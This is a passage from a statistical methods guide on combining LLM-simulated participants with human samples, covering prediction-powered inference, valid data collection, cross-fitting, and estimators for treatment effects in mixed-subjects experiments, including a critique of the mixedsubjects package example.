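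Researchers can also train the predictor on the study's own human answers, for example by fine-tuning a model on their 200 participants. Testing a model on the answers it learned from makes its errors look too small. Cross-fitting corrects this when estimating a mean, and the proof requires only that the trained model get closer to the true averages as the sample grows, at any speed. Training once on all participants and then correcting the variance also works, but so far Lee and Kim have proved this only for kernel ridge regression, a smoothing method.

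Because of the calibration condition, the team should ask the model for each reader's probability of being misled. The model in the running case answers yes or no, and neither answer can equal a true chance of 35%. Suppose that a fifth of readers have a 75% chance of being misled, three tenths a 35% chance, and half a 9% chance, which averages to 30%. A model that reported these chances exactly would have a correlation of 0.55 with the readers' answers. Rounding each chance to a yes or a no would lower the correlation to 0.49 and raise the tuned standard error with 200 people from 2.76 points to 2.86.

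## Collecting the data so that the interval is valid

The tuned interval of 25.3% to 36.4% depends on the two assumptions behind the estimate, that both samples are random draws from the same population and that the model has not learned from the participants' answers. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) add a third in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, that the team has the same descriptive information about every case. They warn that the team can hardly test the first two from the data, so it has to collect the data in a way that makes them hold.

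For the medical summaries, the work runs in this order:

1. Define both populations. The readers might be all adults in one country, and the texts might be every summary that one service produced last month.
2. Draw one random sample of 2,200 cases, each pairing a reader with a summary.
3. Pick 200 of those cases at random and put the question to those 200 people.
4. Before any answers arrive, fix the model version, its settings, the prompt and the number of people.
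5. Run the model on all 2,200 cases in one batch, with the same kind of description of each reader.

Readers in the prediction-only sample don't take part in the study, so their descriptions can come from a survey panel's files or from census records. Hullman and colleagues note that these descriptions must follow the same distribution as the participants', or the team must weight them to match known population figures. Asking a model to invent 2,000 plausible adults would not guarantee a matching distribution.

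### One population, split by chance

When the people who answer are chosen at random, the model's average predictions for the 200 and the 2,000 differ only by chance, and the correction is right on average. Suppose instead that the team advertises online and takes the first 200 volunteers, who read more carefully than most people.

| | Target population | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| True share misled | 30% | 20% |
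| Share the model predicts | 40% | 35% |

With lambda at 1, the estimate is 0.40 + (0.20 − 0.35) = 0.25. The true shares differ by 0.10 but the predicted shares differ by only 0.05, so a bias of 0.05 remains. For any lambda, the remaining bias is the true difference minus lambda times the predicted difference. The human-only estimate, 20%, is off by the full 10 points, so the predictions help. But tuning loses part of this gain because it chooses lambda to reduce variance, without regard to bias. With lambda at 0.43, the estimate is about 22%. If the model had predicted that the volunteers were easier to mislead, at 45%, the untuned estimate would have been 15%, which is worse than the human-only estimate.

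The interval doesn't show any of these problems. With the running case's standard error of 3.5 points, a bias of 5 points lowers coverage from 95% to about 71%. If the team recruits ten times as many volunteers and makes ten times as many predictions, the same bias lowers coverage to below 1%.

Song and colleagues recommend comparing the two samples on every recorded characteristic, such as age and education. The team can also compare the average predictions, but this is a weak check with 200 people, because chance alone makes the two averages differ by about 3.6 points. A test for a difference would detect the 5-point gap above in only about three out of ten studies.

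### The same description and the same model for every case

Suppose the 200 participants fill in a long questionnaire and the team gives their answers to the model, but for the 2,000 others the model gets only age and region. The model might then predict a wrong answer for 40% of the participants and 46% of the others, even though the two groups are comparable. This 6-point gap then counts as a real difference between the groups. At a lambda of 0.43, it adds 2.6 points to the estimate, and querying the model more doesn't remove this error. The simplest solution is to give the model only the information the team has about everybody. Song and colleagues also describe variants that fill in missing characteristics and correct for the errors this introduces.

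Changing the model or its settings between the two samples does the same damage, and a small change can be enough. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 real people who had completed two psychological scales, one on belief in a just world and one on feelings towards Black and white Americans. He varied the model, its temperature (how random its output is) or reasoning effort, the demographic detail in the prompt, and the number of questions per prompt. This gave 252 configurations, most of them defensible. The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the people, but the correlation among the simulated participants ranged from −0.26 to 0.71 depending on the configuration. The configuration closest to the human result gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A team that ran its paired sample at one temperature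 and its prediction-only sample at another would in effect be using two different models.

The team also has to record which answers came from people. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text labelling, found that pooling human and model labels without a correction produced false positives 30% to 38% of the time, instead of the target 5%.

### When the people who answer are not a random draw

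The team can adjust for unequal chances of selection if it knows them. Suppose it worries most about older readers and asks 150 people over 60 and 50 younger ones, out of 1,100 cases in each group. The true overall share of readers misled is 30%. The stereotyping model described earlier overstates the share among older readers by 10 points and understates the share among younger readers by 10. Without an adjustment, the rectifier is −5 points instead of zero, because older people make up three quarters of the paired sample, and the estimate with lambda at 1 is 25%. The human answers alone would give 32.5%, which is half as far from the true share.

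To correct this, the team divides each person's error by that person's chance of selection, as in the design-based method for labelling documents. Each older participant then counts for 7.3 cases and each younger one for 22, the weighted errors cancel, and the estimate returns to 30%. The team can also let the model guide which cases people check, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) does, if the team records each case's probability of selection.

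Usually, though, people decide for themselves whether to answer, so the team must estimate the probability that each person will. Statisticians call answers *missing at random* when the chance of getting one doesn't depend on the answer itself, once recorded facts such as the reader's age or the length of the summary are taken into account. The team can then use those facts to estimate the probabilities and weight the answers accordingly. Every kind of reader must have some chance of answering, because weighting can't make up for a group in which nobody replied.

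Estimated weights may be wrong. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer some insurance with an estimator that also uses a second model, m. The researcher trains m on the human answers to predict a person's answer from the reader's characteristics, the text and the simulated participant's prediction. The estimate is

(average of m over the target cases) + (average of w × (Y − m) over the people approached)

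The weight w is zero for people who don't answer. For those who do, w is the share of cases like theirs in the target population divided by the share among the people approached, then divided by the chance that such a person answers.

The estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning that only one of m and w has to be correct. Suppose half the target population is over 60 but only a quarter of the volunteers are, and that the summaries mislead 35% of older readers and 25% of younger readers in both the population and the volunteer sample. The volunteers' average is then 27.5%, while the population average is 30%.

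| | Correct weights (2 for older, 2/3 for younger) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| m correct for each age group | 30% | 30% |
| m set to 27.5% for everybody | 30% | 27.5% |

In the top row, the errors average zero within each age group, so the weights don't matter. In the bottom left cell, m is too low for older readers and too high for younger ones, and the correct weights add back the missing 2.5 points. With real data, neither model is exactly right. The interval is still valid in large samples if the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than one over the square root of the sample size, so two moderately good models are enough.

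Guerdan and colleagues tested this on ratings of chatbot conversations, varying the mismatch between the raters and the target population, the dropout rate, and the quality of the simulated ratings. On one dataset, GPT-5's ratings stood in for human ones. On the other, which had 300 conversations with 25 real human ratings each, 95% intervals from the doubly robust method covered the true value 86% of the time on average, compared with 1% for tuned prediction-powered inference and 0% for the human average alone. The researchers created these mismatches deliberately, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary study would fail. But the simulated dropout was realistic, since 6.9% and 15.4% of raters in the two original datasets had failed to provide usable ratings.

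Even the doubly robust estimator requires that people with the same recorded characteristics react the same way to a text in both populations. It can correct the bias if the careful volunteers are careful because they are better educated and the team recorded education, but not if they are careful because they are more curious than other people of their age and schooling.

The hardest case is when people's answers affect whether they give them. Suppose 30% of readers misunderstand a summary, and half of those find the task tiresome and quit, while everyone else finishes. Only 17.6% of those who finish then answer wrongly. With the model from the running case, the untuned estimate is 24.1% and the tuned one is 20.4%, both too low. Song and colleagues simulated this problem with house prices by making expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely to have a recorded price. Every method they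 tried was biased, including the analysis without predictions. The team's best protection is to prevent dropout, for instance with a short task that asks the main question early, and to report how many people started but didn't finish.

### Keeping the answers away from the model

If the team fine-tunes a model on its 200 participants until the model reproduces all their answers, the rectifier and the variance of the errors are both exactly zero. The formula then gives the plug-in estimate with the plug-in's narrow interval, although the model may be no more accurate than before about everyone else.

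Overfitting in practice is less extreme, but it can still make the interval invalid. In another test on house prices, Song and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 outside records together with the 1,000 records they then used for the correction. Their 90% intervals for regression coefficients were a third as wide as those from the recorded prices alone, and for three of the four coefficients they contained the true value only 47% to 54% of the time. When they trained on the outside records alone, coverage was close to 90%. With 23,000 outside records, reusing the 1,000 correction records did no visible harm, because those records barely influenced the model.

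Choosing a prompt is a milder form of the same mistake. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, a researcher who compares prompts on labelled data and keeps the best one gets too flattering a measure of its accuracy, even though the model itself never changes. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts on its 200 participants. Each is right 76% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The best of them will appear to be right about 82% of the time, and the untuned interval will be roughly a tenth too narrow, which lowers coverage to about 92%. It is worse to choose a prompt by the result it gives. Each tuned estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 20 will be about 2.5 points too high on average, which is most of a standard error. The promise that a bad prompt only widens the interval holds for a prompt fixed in advance.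 (Prompts for the same model usually share many mistakes, so both figures are on the high side.)

In Cummins's study, the prediction correlation, which is the correlation between simulated and real scores for the same people, ranged from −0.27 to 0.36 on one scale and from −0.25 to 0.32 on the other. With 85 people, the best of about 250 independent configurations with no predictive value would be expected to reach a correlation of about 0.3 by chance. Configurations with extensive demographic details generally did better, so not all were worthless, but a team that kept the top scorer would mostly have been selecting noise. Configurations that did well on one measure also often did badly on another, so none was best overall. Cummins recommends piloting on existing data and preregistering the final configuration.

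If no suitable data exist, the team can set aside some of its own participants. Manning and Horton, whose work Hullman and colleagues describe, divided their experimental scenarios into two sets, using one to find the best mix of prompts and the other to measure its accuracy. If the team chooses its prompt on 50 people, makes the correction with the other 150, and the correlation stays at 0.5, the tuned standard error is 3.28 points. This is slightly worse than the 3.24 it would get from all 200 answers without a model. But the team can also average the 50 people's answers as a separate human-only estimate. Combining the two estimates, each weighted by its precision, gives a standard error of 2.92 points. The search is worthwhile if it raises the correlation from 0.50 to about 0.55.

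Fine-tuning needs more answers than choosing a prompt does, and Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a version of cross-fitting that uses every answer for both training and correction. With 200 people and ten groups, it works like this:

1. Divide the participants at random into ten groups of 20.
2. Train ten models, each on the 180 people outside one group.
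3. Have each model predict the answers of the 20 people it did not see, and average the errors over all 200.
4. Have all ten models predict the 2,000 other cases, average those predictions, and subtract the average error (prediction minus answer).

Each model's errors are measured only on people it was not trained on, so its average prediction has the same expected value in both samples, and the estimate of a mean is unbiased. The interval is harder to justify because the ten models share most of their training data. Zrnic and Candès prove that it is valid in large samples if training is stable, meaning that models trained on different samples of people make increasingly similar predictions as the samples grow. Under this condition, the interval is valid even if all the models are wrong in the same way. Stability is difficult to verify for a complex model, but the intervals had the right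 coverage in their experiments.

They compared the method with splitting the data, using satellite images and as few as 319 field-checked plots to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. Cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either the field data alone or splitting, which discards the training cases. But on the house prices, Song and colleagues found that cross-prediction with a weak predictor was no better than using the recorded prices alone, and sometimes worse, because the original version has no tuning weight. They also warn that every training choice, including which settings to use, must be made inside the training groups.

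It matters much less here that the model has memorised the study texts than it does when a researcher uses simulated participants alone. Hullman and colleagues point out that, for the corrected estimate, it is enough that the model did not train on the study's own samples. Suppose the model memorised a fifth of the summaries and makes no average error on them, but overstates the share misled by 10 points on the rest. If the team samples summaries at random, the rectifier is about −8 points, which is right for the whole population. But if participants read only the memorised summaries, the rectifier is zero and the estimate is 8 points too high. The guarantee also fails if the model trained on a public dataset containing the participants' actual answers.

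The team must also fix the number of people in advance, because an ordinary interval contains the true value less often than it should if the team keeps checking the data and stops when it likes the result. For example, if the true value is 30% and the team checks at five evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as its 95% interval excludes 30%, it will wrongly exclude the true value in about 14% of studies. A team that wants to stop early needs the wider kind of interval in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference*, which remains valid whenever the team stops.

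### Texts are a sample too

The team wants to know about all the service's summaries but can test only some of them. Hullman and colleagues cite the psychologist Herbert Clark's 1973 argument that the materials in an experiment are usually a sample from a larger set, and that researchers should analyse them that way. Guerdan and colleagues likewise define the target population by both the people and the texts they rate.

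Suppose 1,000 people each read one of 20 summaries, 50 people to a summary. Some summaries are more misleading than others, and the share of readers misled has a standard deviation of 15 points from one summary to the next, around an average of 30%. The total variance of the answers, 0.21, then splits into 0.0225 between summaries and 0.1875 among readers of the same summary. The variance of the estimate is

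0.0225/(number of summaries) + 0.1875/(number of people)

| Design | Part due to summaries | Part due to readers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 20 summaries | 0.00113 | 0.00019 | 3.6 points |
| 10,000 people, 20 summaries | 0.00113 | 0.00002 | 3.4 points |
| 200 people, 200 summaries | 0.00011 | 0.00094 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 people, 200 summaries | 0.00011 | 0.00019 | 1.7 points |

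Suppose 1,000 people each read one of 20 summaries. The usual formula ignores the variation between summaries and gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so its 95% interval would have coverage of about 57%. Having all 1,000 people read all 20 summaries would make little difference, because the error due to the choice of summaries stays the same. A study of 200 people who each read a different summary would be more precise than one of 10,000 people who share 20. To get a valid interval when people share summaries, the team can average the answers to each summary and treat the 20 averages as the sample.

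Predictions about further summaries can reduce the part of the variance due to summaries, at best multiplying it by 1 − r². Here r is the correlation, across summaries, between the share of readers the model predicts will be misled and the true share. With 20 summaries and r = 0.5, unlimited predictions about other summaries help about as much as testing 7 more, and the standard error falls from 3.6 points to 3.2. With r = 0.85, they would help about as much as testing 52 more, and the standard error would be 2.2. The correlation may well be higher for summaries than for individual readers, since averaging removes much of what is unpredictable about people. But the team has only 20 summaries from which to estimate r, and an observed value of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

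Simulating more readers of the same 20 summaries does not reduce this part of the variance. Even when the texts are fixed, adding simulated readers soon brings little benefit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models on four simulation tasks and found little improvement beyond 50 to 100 simulated people. The money is better spent on queries about new summaries.

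New predictions also can't make up for a poor choice of texts. If the service covers all of medicine but all 20 summaries are about heart disease, the rectifier measures the model's errors only on heart disease, which causes the same kind of bias as with the volunteers. Even if the summaries are drawn at random from last month's, the interval is valid only for that month's summaries, and the service may have changed how it writes them since then.

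## Estimating the effect of a text in a mixed-subjects experiment

Suppose the team now wants to test adding one sentence to each summary stating how many patients in 100 the treatment helps. It wants to know how much this lowers the share of readers misled. Each of the 200 participants still reads a different summary, with 100 randomly assigned to the original version and the other 100 to the revised one.

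Each reader has two *potential answers*, Y(1) if they read the revised version and Y(0) if they read the original. The *average treatment effect* is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the target population. The team sees only one of the two answers from each person. But because the versions are assigned at random, the average answer in the revised group minus the average in the original group is an unbiased estimate of the effect.

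If 30 of the 100 people who read the original text give a wrong answer, and 20 of the 100 who read the revision do, the estimated effect on the error rate is −10 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.21/100 + 0.16/100) = 0.061, or 6.1 points. The 95% interval runs from −21.9 to +1.9 points, so the added sentence may have had no effect.

Predictions can narrow this interval too. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka formalise the mixed-subjects design for randomised trials. They derive a family of estimators that are unbiased at any sample size if, as before, both samples come from one population and no answers leak to the model, and if the versions are randomly assigned in both samples.

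### Seven estimators

Van Loon and Kanopka's *mixedsubjects* (2026), a free package for the statistical language R, contains seven estimators of the effect. H1 is the average human answer among people who read the revised version, P1 is the average prediction for those people, and Q1 is the average prediction about the revised version in the prediction-only sample. H0, P0 and Q0 are the same three averages for the original.

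| Estimator | Formula | Has the lowest variance when |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | H1 − H0 | the predictions are noise |
| GREG | (H1 + Q1 − P1) − (H0 + Q0 − P0) | predictions are nearly perfect, the prediction-only sample is huge, and each reader has one prediction |
| PPI++ | (H1 + λ(Q1 − P1)) − (H0 + λ(Q0 − P0)) | each reader has one prediction, and the model does equally well on both versions |
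| Doubly tuned (D-T) | (H1 + λ1(Q1 − P1)) − (H0 + λ0(Q0 − P0)) | each reader has one prediction, and the model does better on one version |
| Difference in predictions (DiP) | D + (H1 − P1) − (H0 − P0) | each reader has two predictions, both nearly perfect |
| DiP++ | λD + (H1 − λP1) − (H0 − λP0) | each reader has two correlated predictions of similar quality |
| Doubly tuned DiP (D-T DiP) | E + (H1 − λ1P1) − (H0 − λ0P0) | each reader has two correlated predictions of unequal quality |

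The first four estimators need at most one prediction per reader, for the version that reader was assigned. For the last three, the model must predict how each reader in the prediction-only sample would answer for both versions, f(1) and f(0). D is the average of f(1) − f(0) over that sample, and E is the average of λ1f(1) − λ0f(0).

GREG applies the original prediction-powered method to each version separately, although survey statisticians use that name for the tuned estimator. The package's manual also equates GREG with the design-based method of Egami and colleagues, but the two are the same only if the researcher skips that method's additional model and uses the language model's labels directly.

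The tuned estimators choose lambda to minimise the variance. PPI++ uses one weight for both versions, while D-T uses one for each. In D-T DiP the two weights depend on each other, because the same simulated readers supply both predictions, so the package solves for them together. It estimates all these weights by cross-fitting, by default with two halves of the paired sample.

Suppose that the model predicts a wrong answer for 40% of the people who read the original and for 42% of the simulated readers, as in the running case. For the revised version, the figures are 30% and 29%. The correlation between predictions and answers is 0.5 within each version. The team can make 2,000 queries for the prediction-only sample. It can query the model once for each of 2,000 simulated readers, half of them for each version, or twice for each of 1,000 simulated readers, once for each version. In the second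 case, suppose that a reader's two predictions correlate at 0.6 and that the averages are the same as in the first.

| Estimator | Weight on revised, original | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0, 0 | −10.0 points | 6.1 points |
| GREG | 1, 1 | −13.0 | 6.8 |
| PPI++ | 0.41, 0.41 | −11.2 | 5.3 |
| D-T | 0.40, 0.43 | −11.2 | 5.3 |
| DiP | 1, 1 | −13.0 | 6.6 |
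| DiP++ | 0.44, 0.44 | −11.3 | 5.3 |
| D-T DiP | 0.42, 0.45 | −11.3 | 5.3 |

With PPI++ the interval runs from −21.7 to −0.8, which just excludes zero. The effective sample size is about 259 people, so the predictions added as much precision as about 59 more participants would have. Tuning matters a good deal here, though the four tuned estimators give nearly the same results.

The model's forecast of the effect does not affect any of these estimates. If the model raised every prediction about the revised version by 20 points, Q1 and P1 would rise by the same amount and the change would cancel. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 with the effects of past experiments therefore doesn't help the team at this stage. Even a model that forecast the effect of the new sentence exactly would not narrow the interval if it could not predict which readers of the same version would be misled.

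### Why predict both versions for the same reader

When each simulated reader sees one version, chance may put more of the easily misled readers in one half than the other. The difference between the two halves' average predictions then mixes the effect of the text with a difference between readers. When the model predicts both answers for the same reader, whatever it believes about that reader in general appears in both predictions and drops out of the difference. In symbols,

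var(f(1) − f(0)) = var(f(1)) + var(f(0)) − 2 cov(f(1), f(0))

so the higher the covariance, the less the average difference varies from sample to sample. In the table above this hardly showed, because the prediction-only sample was already large. The predictions' variance, divided by 1,000, was small beside the human terms, divided by 100. Differencing helps most when the predictions are good or the prediction-only sample is not much larger than the paired one.

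In *Comparing Estimators Under Different Data-Generating Processes* (2026), the mixedsubjects package's developers ran six simulations of 2,000 experiments each. Each experiment had 200 participants and 400 or 500 simulated readers, except those in the last simulation, which had 100 participants. The figures are the variances of the estimates, in thousandths.

| Situation | Difference in means | GREG | PPI++ | D-T | DiP | DiP++ | D-T DiP |
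|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions are noise | 19.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 | 19.7 | 44.2 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| The two predictions correlate negatively | 22.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The model does well on one version only | 19.5 | 22.3 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 18.4 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Both predictions share a large error | 19.5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| A shared error, and one version predicted better | 19.5 | 54.1 | 17.6 | 17.2 | 39.1 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
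| Predictions are nearly perfect | 41.7 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

In the third row, the simulated model's predictions correlate with the answers at about 0.95 for one version and 0.22 for the other. Separate weights let the estimate rely on the good predictions and ignore the poor ones, while a single weight has to compromise between the two. This could easily happen in a real experiment, since a model's training data may include thousands of summaries like the original and none with the new sentence.

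The fourth row shows the cancelling most clearly. The model's prediction for each reader is wrong by the same amount for both versions, so subtracting one prediction from the other removes the error. But the error still affects the part of the estimate that uses human answers, because each participant answered only one version. DiP with its weight fixed at 1 therefore does worse than DiP++.

Differencing appears to help most in the last row, where almost all of the variation between readers cancels. But that row assumes a correlation of 0.995 between predictions and answers, and nobody has come near that with simulated participants. The first row is closer to the team's worst case, where the most flexible estimator has a variance only 1.6% higher than the human-only estimate. A team that chooses D-T DiP in advance therefore risks only a small loss of precision.

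For a fixed number of queries, predicting each simulated reader's answers to both versions lowers the variance only if the two predictions correlate positively. The developers conclude that the difference-in-predictions (DiP) estimators have an advantage whatever the sign of the correlation, because they use every simulated reader for both versions instead of half the readers for each. This is true for a fixed number of readers, but predicting both answers takes twice as many queries. In the second row's simulation, DiP used 1,000 queries and GREG used 500. With 1,000 queries about 1,000 different readers, GREG's variance would have been about 4.6 thousandths, against 7.7 for DiP.

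The two predictions will usually correlate positively for two versions of a text, since a reader who struggles with one is likely to struggle with the other. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) recommends D-T DiP when the predictions correlate positively and D-T when they don't or when the researcher is unsure.

The package can also run all seven estimators with one command, which is convenient for a pilot. In the introductory example, their estimates range from 0.15 to 0.50. After the pilot, a team might be tempted to run them all and report the estimate it likes best. This would repeat the mistake of choosing a prompt by its result, so the team should choose its estimator before the answers arrive.

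### A flaw in the introductory example

That spread is wider than it should be. The example simulates an experiment with 200 participants and 1,000 simulated readers, and the true effect is 0.30 on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1. These are the printed estimates:

| Estimator | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| GREG | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
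| PPI++ | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.56 |
| D-T | 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.55 |
| DiP | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.34 |
| DiP++ | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.38 |
| D-T DiP | 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.36 |

The tuned figures change slightly each time the code runs because the package splits the participants at random. All seven intervals contain 0.30, but chance explains only some of the differences between the estimates. The difference in means is about one and a half standard errors too high by chance. The three lowest estimates are low for another reason, which is visible in the code.

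The code gives each person a single outcome. It comes from a distribution with mean 0.30 for people in the treatment group and mean 0 for people in the control group. The code then makes both predictions from that one outcome:

- treated prediction = 0.6 × outcome + noise
- control prediction = 0.5 × outcome + noise

It does the same for the 1,000 simulated readers, half of whom it assigns to each group. The noise averages zero, so the expected averages are:

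| | Treatment group | Control group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Treated prediction | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Control prediction | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |

For DiP, the first term is the average difference between the two predictions over all simulated readers, 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015. The correction for the treatment group is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12, and the correction for the control group is 0 − 0 = 0. The expected estimate is

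0.015 + 0.12 − 0 = 0.135

which is less than half of the true effect. With a common weight lambda the expected estimate is 0.30 − 0.165λ, so tuning reduces the error only slightly. At DiP++'s printed weight of 0.88 it is about 0.155.

The error comes from how the code builds the predictions, not from the estimator. A treated prediction should predict what a person would answer if treated, whichever group that person is in. Here, the treated prediction for someone in the control group is 0.6 times that person's untreated outcome. If the code had drawn two outcomes for each person, Y(0) with mean 0 and Y(1) = Y(0) + 0.30, and built each prediction from the matching outcome, the treated prediction would average 0.18 in both groups and the control prediction would average 0. The first term would then be 0.18, and the estimate would be 0.18 + 0.12 − 0 = 0.30. The developers built their data this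 way for the six simulations described above, where the average DiP estimate was never more than about 0.003 from the truth.

GREG, PPI++ and D-T avoid the problem because they compare the treated participants' predictions under treatment with those of simulated readers also assigned to treatment. Both sets of predictions average 0.18, so the mistake cancels.

Readers cannot detect these problems from the intervals. DiP's standard error in this example should be about 0.10, and with a bias of 0.165 its 95% interval would contain the true effect in about 65% of repeated experiments. With five times as many participants and simulated readers, coverage would fall to about 6%. The guide draws attention to D-T DiP's smaller standard error, but a reader who chose the estimator with the narrowest interval would pick one of the three that are wrong.

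A real study can go wrong in the same way if the description of a person given to the model includes anything that happened after assignment. Suppose the team tells the model how long each participant spent on the summary, or how confident that participant felt afterwards. If the new sentence changes reading time or confidence, the description depends on which version the person read, and so do both predictions. The method in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) explicitly requires the predictions for each person to be independent of that person's assignment. It is safest to give the model only what the team knew before assigning participants.

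Because texts are assigned at random, the average treated prediction should be the same in both groups apart from sampling error, and the team can check this. In the package's example, the expected gap among the 1,000 simulated readers is 0.18, more than three and a half times its standard error of 0.05.

### Working without a prediction-only sample

If the difference between a reader's two predictions, f(1) − f(0), is the same for everyone, its variance is zero and simulating more readers adds no information about its average. DiP++ then amounts to *covariate adjustment*, a standard technique in randomised trials. The researcher takes a characteristic that predicts the outcome, checks whether chance has distributed it unevenly between the groups, and corrects for the imbalance. Here the characteristic is the prediction, and the two groups of participants are compared with each other.

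This method needs far fewer queries. The team asks the model to predict each participant's answer to both versions, which takes 400 queries for the 200 participants. It then combines each participant's two predictions into one score and subtracts that score from the participant's actual answer before comparing the groups. The standard error is about 5.4 points if the prediction for one version adds no information about answers to the other version beyond what that version's own prediction provides. The 2,000 extra queries about other readers reduced it to 5.3. They help only to the extent that the model expects the new sentence to affect some readers more than others. The prediction-only sample was far more valuable for estimating the share of readers misled, because the team had no second random group to compare with in that case.

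Lowe and colleagues use predictions in this way in three existing studies. They add the language model's prediction to each person's recorded characteristics, then predict that person's outcome under both conditions using models fitted to everyone else. They subtract an average of these two predictions from the person's actual outcome and compare the groups. The average is a simple one when the groups are the same size, and otherwise gives more weight to the prediction for the smaller group's condition. The estimate is unbiased however bad the language model is, and in moderate to large samples a useless prediction does not reduce precision.

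In a study of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, D.C., researchers first asked the model directly whether each defendant would be arrested again within four years. It predicted that none would. Because the predictions were all the same, they could not correlate with the outcomes, and no estimator could use them. The researchers then showed the model two defendants at a time, asked which was more likely to re-offend, and counted how often it chose each one. They presented every pair in both orders because the model slightly favoured whichever defendant came first. This took about 100,000 comparisons with GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, and cost six dollars. To get information beyond what age and criminal record already provided, they compared only defendants for whom an ordinary statistical model had made similar predictions. A team whose simulated readers all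 answer alike could similarly ask the model which of two readers is more likely to be misled.

Their largest gain in precision came from a trial of open access, which tested whether making scientific papers free to read raises their citations. When the model had the abstracts, the gain in one setting was equivalent to having nearly 50% more papers. They attribute this mainly to the model's ability to turn text into usable numbers, and less to its general knowledge.

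Predictions of people's attitudes have given smaller gains. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026), including the model's predictions in a standard regression lowered the variance by 13.7% in an experiment on green energy and 2.1% in one on organ donation. The reductions were slightly larger when the regression included the predictions for both conditions. Adding 27 scales from a survey participants had completed beforehand raised the reductions to 16.4% and 4.5%. In the organ donation study, the correlation between predictions and answers within each condition was only 0.11 to 0.13. By the formula, a correlation of 0.12 removes about 1.4% of the variance, which is equivalent to adding about three participants to an experiment with 200 people.

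### Combining several outcome models

These results raise the question of what to compare the predictions with. Researchers usually know their participants' age, education and politics, and can adjust for them without a language model. *Can language models boost the power of randomized experiments without statistical bias?* (2025) notes, however, that they often rely on a few hand-picked characteristics. If the model's predictions mostly reflect the same characteristics, they may add little. Ideally, a team could use whichever predictions turned out to be better, those from the language model or those from participants' characteristics, without having to choose beforehand.

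De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, propose an estimator that does this using only the people in the experiment. An *outcome model* is any rule that predicts a person's answer under each condition. For any outcome model, and with half the participants in each group, they calculate a score for each person:

f(1) − f(0), plus 2(Y − f(1)) if the person read the revised version, or minus 2(Y − f(0)) if the person read the original

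The factor of 2 is one divided by a participant's chance of reading that version. The average score is an unbiased estimate of the effect, because the corrections again cancel the model's average errors. This method is augmented inverse-probability weighting applied to a trial.

The procedure then has four steps.

1. Fit one outcome model to the experiment's own data, with cross-fitting.
2. Have several language models predict every participant's answer under both conditions, and treat each language model as a further outcome model.
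3. Calculate the scores, and from them an estimate of the effect, for every outcome model.
4. Average the estimates, with weights that add up to 1 and make the variance of the average as small as possible.

Suppose the team's own regression estimates the effect with a standard error of 5.8 points, an estimate that uses a language model has a standard error of 6.0, and the two estimates correlate at 0.8. The best weights are 0.58 and 0.42, and the combined standard error is 5.6. The language model improves the result even though its estimate is less precise, because its errors are partly different from the regression's. If that estimate were much worse, its weight would shrink towards zero, leaving roughly the team's own regression. De Bartolomeis and colleagues prove that in large samples the combined estimate is at least as precise as the best estimate that goes into it. Angelopoulos and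 colleagues' tuning weight has a weaker guarantee, because it falls back on the human-only estimate, unadjusted for age or education.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested the estimator on published survey experiments by repeatedly drawing small groups of participants from each study and treating the full study's result as the truth. They combined predictions from three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, averaging each model's predictions over ten wordings of the prompt. In the three main studies, the combined estimator lowered the variance by 5% to 30% in small samples, depending on the study and the comparison estimator. At 75 participants, it matched the precision of the standard adjusted estimator with up to 20% fewer people.

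With larger samples, the advantage over the standard adjusted estimator shrank to 2% or 3%. A regression fitted to 50 people is unreliable, and a language model that has learned about people from other sources can make up for some of the missing data. With 200 people, the regression performs almost as well, and a 2.5% reduction in variance is equivalent to adding only about five participants. Because the gain from predictions depends heavily on the comparison, a team that wants to know whether a language model has helped should compare the result with an analysis that already adjusts for everything the team knows about its readers.

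Another study in the same paper used an image as its treatment. The estimator's variance was up to 37% lower than that of the plain difference in means and 5% to 12% lower than that of the other estimators. Memorised results are unlikely to explain the gains, because the study's data appeared after GPT-4o's training had ended. Larger models predicted better than smaller ones, and averaging over more prompts improved the predictions further, so newer models may do better.

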